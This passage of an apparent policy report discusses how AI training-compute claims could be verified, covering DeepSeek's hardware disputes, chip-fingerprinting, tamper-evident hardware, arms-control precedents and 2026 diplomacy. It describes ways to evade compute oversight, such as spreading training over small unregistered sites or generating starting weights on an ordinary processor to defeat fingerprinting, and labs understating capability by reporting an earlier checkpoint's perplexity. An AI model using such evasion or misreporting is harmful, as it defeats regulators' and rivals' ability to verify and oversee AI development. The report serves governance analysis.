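Rahman does not expect internet monitoring to find the sites, because their encrypted traffic would be easy to disguise and smaller than that of many households. Limiting household internet speeds would hurt other users, but a strict limit could still be useful inside a monitored data centre, because at 10 megabits a second the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million.

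Rahman instead recommends a chip register, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and a limit on memory as well as speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site with 50 A100s stays below the speed limit of 16 H100s but has more than three times their memory. If any site with more memory than 16 H100s also had to register, the largest model that fits on an unregistered site would shrink from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more.

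The authorities are much more likely to notice a large operation than a small one. A site with 16 H100s would draw about 19 kilowatts by Scher and Thiergart's figures, as much as 18 homes. If each site independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being discovered, the authorities would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of 4,706 sites, but only a 3% chance of finding at least one of 34. The larger operation would also need thousands of deliveries and a big workforce, and Rahman thinks a private company could hardly spend billions of dollars on chips unnoticed. A government could hide the purchases more easily, and Rahman considers whistleblower programmes much less effective against governments.

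The 34 sites would hold only 544 chips in total. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to find hidden collections of thousands of high-end chips, even if spread over many places. A patient developer could therefore cross the EU threshold with fewer chips than those layers were designed to find. A register of individual chips might still reveal such a collection, but only if the register included almost every chip in existence.

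## Compute claims made to a rival state

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that rivalled leading American ones, and reported that training it took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. The American government had a strong interest in whether the figure was true, because it restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The low figure suggested that Chinese companies could keep up with few chips, but if it was false, DeepSeek might have had chips it should not have been able to buy.

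Most developers disclose even less that a foreign government could check. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026, found little information about their hardware.

### Checking DeepSeek's figure from outside

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters. It uses 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

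6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is about a third of the EU threshold. Spread over 2.788 million hours, this is 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, so DeepSeek achieved about 33% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Meta managed 38–43% with Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's figure is plausible, especially as it did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which has twice the peak speed.

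Other figures would have passed the same check. Half the reported hours would imply 33% of the 8-bit peak, which is also believable. DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the hours, and if it had actually trained on twice as many tokens for twice as long as it reported, the speed per chip would be the same.

The calculation also can't distinguish an H800 from an H100, which was the important difference under American export law. Allen testified to the House science committee that Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China for about a year, until October 2023, and that Chinese companies bought an enormous number. H100s were never legal to export there in that period, so a company with smuggled H100s would have had an obvious reason to call them H800s.

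### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek reached the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, as heise online's *DeepSeek* explains. At that price, the run would have lasted about 57 days on the 2,048 chips the company reported using. DeepSeek warned that the cost left out earlier research and experiments. The EU would also let a provider omit failed experiments, but a rival government wants to know what the company can train next, which depends on all its chips.

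Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips. They believed these included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and rejected a claim that all 50,000 were H100s. They also noted that DeepSeek's original paper on R1, a reasoning model built on V3, gave no compute figure, and thought the omission was deliberate. Eight months later, DeepSeek published a figure equivalent to about $294,000 of chip time.

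Some of the best evidence for DeepSeek's account comes from a critic, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee. In January 2026 he accused Nvidia of helping DeepSeek despite the export controls. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that he cited records of Nvidia helping DeepSeek get more out of H800 processors. Nvidia had already said that its own review showed DeepSeek using lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s, although it had a commercial interest in that finding.

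Both sides could be right. If DeepSeek had 20,000 H800s and H100s, the declared run would have used about 1.6% of their annual capacity. The rest could have gone to experiments, trading, serving users or another model.

### Traces of Blackwell chips

The same dispute arose over DeepSeek's next major model. In February 2026 a senior American official alleged that DeepSeek had trained it on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that the US bars from export to China. According to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, the official would not explain the government's basis for the allegation and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used the chips.

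In November an outside group, Unemployment Labs, published evidence that anyone could examine. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* relies on traces of a model's random starting weights that survive training. The software that draws the random numbers divides the work among a chip's processor cores. Blackwells have more cores than Hoppers, so the same seed gives a different arrangement of numbers on each. The group searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces.

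With so many combinations, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result is from random variation. Six models from four Chinese companies, including both versions of DeepSeek's V4, matched Blackwell chips at 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It matched DeepSeek's V3 to a Hopper chip but can't tell whether that chip was an H800 or an H100.

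This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4's starting weights on Blackwells, and weaker evidence that it used Blackwells for the rest of the training. It does not show that anyone broke the law. In China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), the investor Stephen Wu points out that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", so a customer in Shenzhen can log in to a data centre in Malaysia. The same article repeats a report that DeepSeek had thousands of chips taken apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia called that report "far-fetched".

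A developer that knows about the test can defeat it by generating a model's starting weights on an ordinary processor. China also could not apply the test to most leading American models, because their developers keep the weights secret.

### A regulator at home and a rival abroad

American officials had to infer DeepSeek's hardware from sales records, intelligence and published weights because they could not order the company to open its logs. Domestic regulators have more direct methods, though their powers vary. The EU's AI Office, for example, can demand documents but has no clear power to search a data centre.

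| | Domestic regulator | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Can order the developer, its cloud provider and its electricity company to produce them | Gets what a treaty provides, what its own companies hold and what its spies obtain |
| Inspections | Depend on national law | Depend on the other government's consent, usually through a treaty |
| Employees | Can report with legal protection | May face prosecution for espionage |
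| False statements | Can lead to fines or prison | Can lead to sanctions or the end of an agreement |
| Disputes | Go to a court that both sides must obey | Have no such court |

A rival state can compel its own companies to disclose what they sold, but sellers may not know, or want to know, where their products end up. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Nvidia told the White House it had cut off Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of smuggling chips to China, but that Bloomberg found later imports.

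National totals are just as uncertain. One set of Epoch AI estimates of Chinese chip holdings relies on Nvidia's reported sales and does not explicitly model smuggled chips. *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026) cites a separate Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is enough power for about 1.25 million H100s at 1.2 kilowatts each, though the two estimates may cover different chips. Even 1.25 million H100s could perform about 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, nearly 40 times California's threshold.

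A state can also put far more effort into cheating than a company can. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Methods that work well domestically may therefore fail against a rival state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

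### Why a foreign signature carries less weight

When a developer signs a compute figure for its own regulator, the signature is useful mainly because the developer faces penalties if the figure is false. A rival state can't rely on those penalties, because the developer's government may decide not to prosecute or may have ordered the false statement.

The government might understate a military project to avoid alarming a rival or to appear to comply with a treaty. It might want a commercial training run to look cheap, so that foreign politicians conclude that export controls are pointless. Or it might exaggerate its computing power to deter an attack. The US and Chinese governments could both have these motives.

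Supporting documents are weaker evidence when a claim is made to a rival state. A cloud company's invoice is useful to a domestic regulator because the cloud company has little reason to lie for its customer. But if both companies answer to a government that wants to deceive the rival, that government may have dictated both the invoice and the customer's matching log. It could also dictate the findings of an auditor from that country.

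A commitment keeps more of its value as evidence because no foreign government can alter the rival state's copy. If the rival receives the root of a Merkle tree before training starts, that root is fixed, although the record behind it could still be false.

### Chips that both sides could trust

If every AI chip had a FlexHEG to count and sign its operations, both sides would have to trust that device instead of the developer. The verifier accepts the device's signature because the manufacturer has certified its public key. Anyone who controls certification can certify a fake device, and anyone who can approve software updates can change what a real device counts.

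If Nvidia held those powers, China would have to trust a company that the American government can give orders to. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied installing. The US, in turn, would worry about chips in China, where engineers could take them apart with the government's help. The two countries could split the signing keys so that every update needed approval from both, but then either could block an urgent repair.

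Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to design a FlexHEG for states that distrust each other. The quickest is to review an existing design, but commercial security chips have to resist thieves and competitors, not governments. A review can also miss subtle weaknesses, and they mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

The second option is to design the device together, with each side justifying every choice to the other. They think this may be necessary for the physical enclosure, because engineers can't prove mathematically that a box resists tampering as they sometimes can for software.

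States that can't cooperate that closely could each build their own monitoring processor and put both in every device. The device would lock if the two outputs differed, so neither state could falsify a total alone. Both processors could sit inside nested enclosures, one from each state. Aarne and Petrie give an illustrative rise in overhead from 5% to 10%, which they consider bearable. But a government could disable devices remotely by making its processor give a different output, so the states would need to agree on what happens after a mismatch.

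Even if a processor's design is trusted, the factory could build something else. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie propose posting representatives at the factory, requiring authorisation before the production machines can make any other design, and having someone other than the manufacturer test every processor. Each customer would receive a random selection of devices, so a government that sabotaged one batch could not arrange to buy it.

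The hardware could be secure enough to support compute claims before it is secure enough to protect the models themselves. Stealing a powerful model might require tampering with only one device, whereas falsifying the compute total for a large run would require tampering with many.

None of this is close to deployment. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, including compute meters on chips and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least mature. H100s already have counters for operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop proper meters and another four years to deploy them widely. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips, which would give inspectors more factories to watch. Because no device can resist every attack,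 Ansari recommends settling for devices that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors do with their seals.

### Missiles, chemicals and germs

Arms control treaties have given rival states very different amounts of access. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the US and Russia could each deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Twice a year, they exchanged lists of these weapons and their bases, and every missile had its own identifier. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, in which inspectors chose a missile after arriving at a base and counted its warheads. Separately, each country could check by satellite without getting the other's consent each time.

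Rival states could exchange lists of their data centres, and inspectors could count the chips in a few chosen at random. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a list of data centres is less useful to competitors than descriptions of the work done there, so governments may be more willing to share the list. But there are millions of AI chips, satellites can't see them inside buildings, and a correct count does not show how much compute went into each model.

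New START also shows how quickly access can end. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than New START because it covers factories with civilian uses as well as weapons. Member states declare their stockpiles and relevant plants to an international organisation, the OPCW, which inspects them. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons were harder to account for. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, then amended its declaration repeatedly as inspectors found gaps. The OPCW never accepted the declaration as accurate and complete, and its investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017. New authorities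 offered to help find what remained, but only after the government fell in December 2024.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one. Publicly accusing another state strains relations, and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser. The same power in an AI treaty might also go unused unless random inspections were routine.

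The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. After signing it, the Soviet Union built up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian institutes. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from defectors, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Members have exchanged annual reports on their laboratories since 1987, but no international body verifies them. In 2001 the US rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. AI companies could raise both objections to inspections of training runs, since civilian and military work can look alike in a data centre, as in a biology laboratory.

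DeepSeek's figure is most like those annual reports, because a government can read it but has no agreed way to check it. The chemical weapons system is probably the best of the three models for a compute treaty, because it covers ordinary industry as well as arsenals. Syria's case suggests, though, that a compute treaty would need a better way to find what nobody declared.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

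Governments are still discussing whether to have a global agreement on AI. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. That oversight could include checking compute claims, but only if governments gave the overseers access.

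Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The US and China did not sign, so it does not help either country verify the other's claims.

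The EU hopes that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections will make a global pact easier to reach. Uuk describes EU efforts to raise the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, which the groups behind the November open letter want the EU to support.

### Promises between laboratories

American laboratories have also started making promises to one another about the pace of development. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Competitors can't see Anthropic's chips, so they have to take its word that the run has not begun.

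The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web (November 2026), reports that their suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the average loss per token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity.

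Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

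Gaming is an especially serious risk under a limit, because a laboratory would want its model to look worse than it is. It could report the perplexity of an earlier checkpoint. A zero-knowledge proof like the one Liang and colleagues designed could confirm the score, but the laboratory could still commit to the weaker model and leave out the stronger one.

OpenAI and Anthropic operate under the same courts. They could sign a contract that allowed an auditor to inspect both companies and penalized false figures, though competition law might limit what they could agree to. Staff also move between American laboratories and may know if a figure is false. These checks would largely not apply to a Chinese laboratory, but if it published its weights, anyone could measure the model's perplexity without asking for its records.
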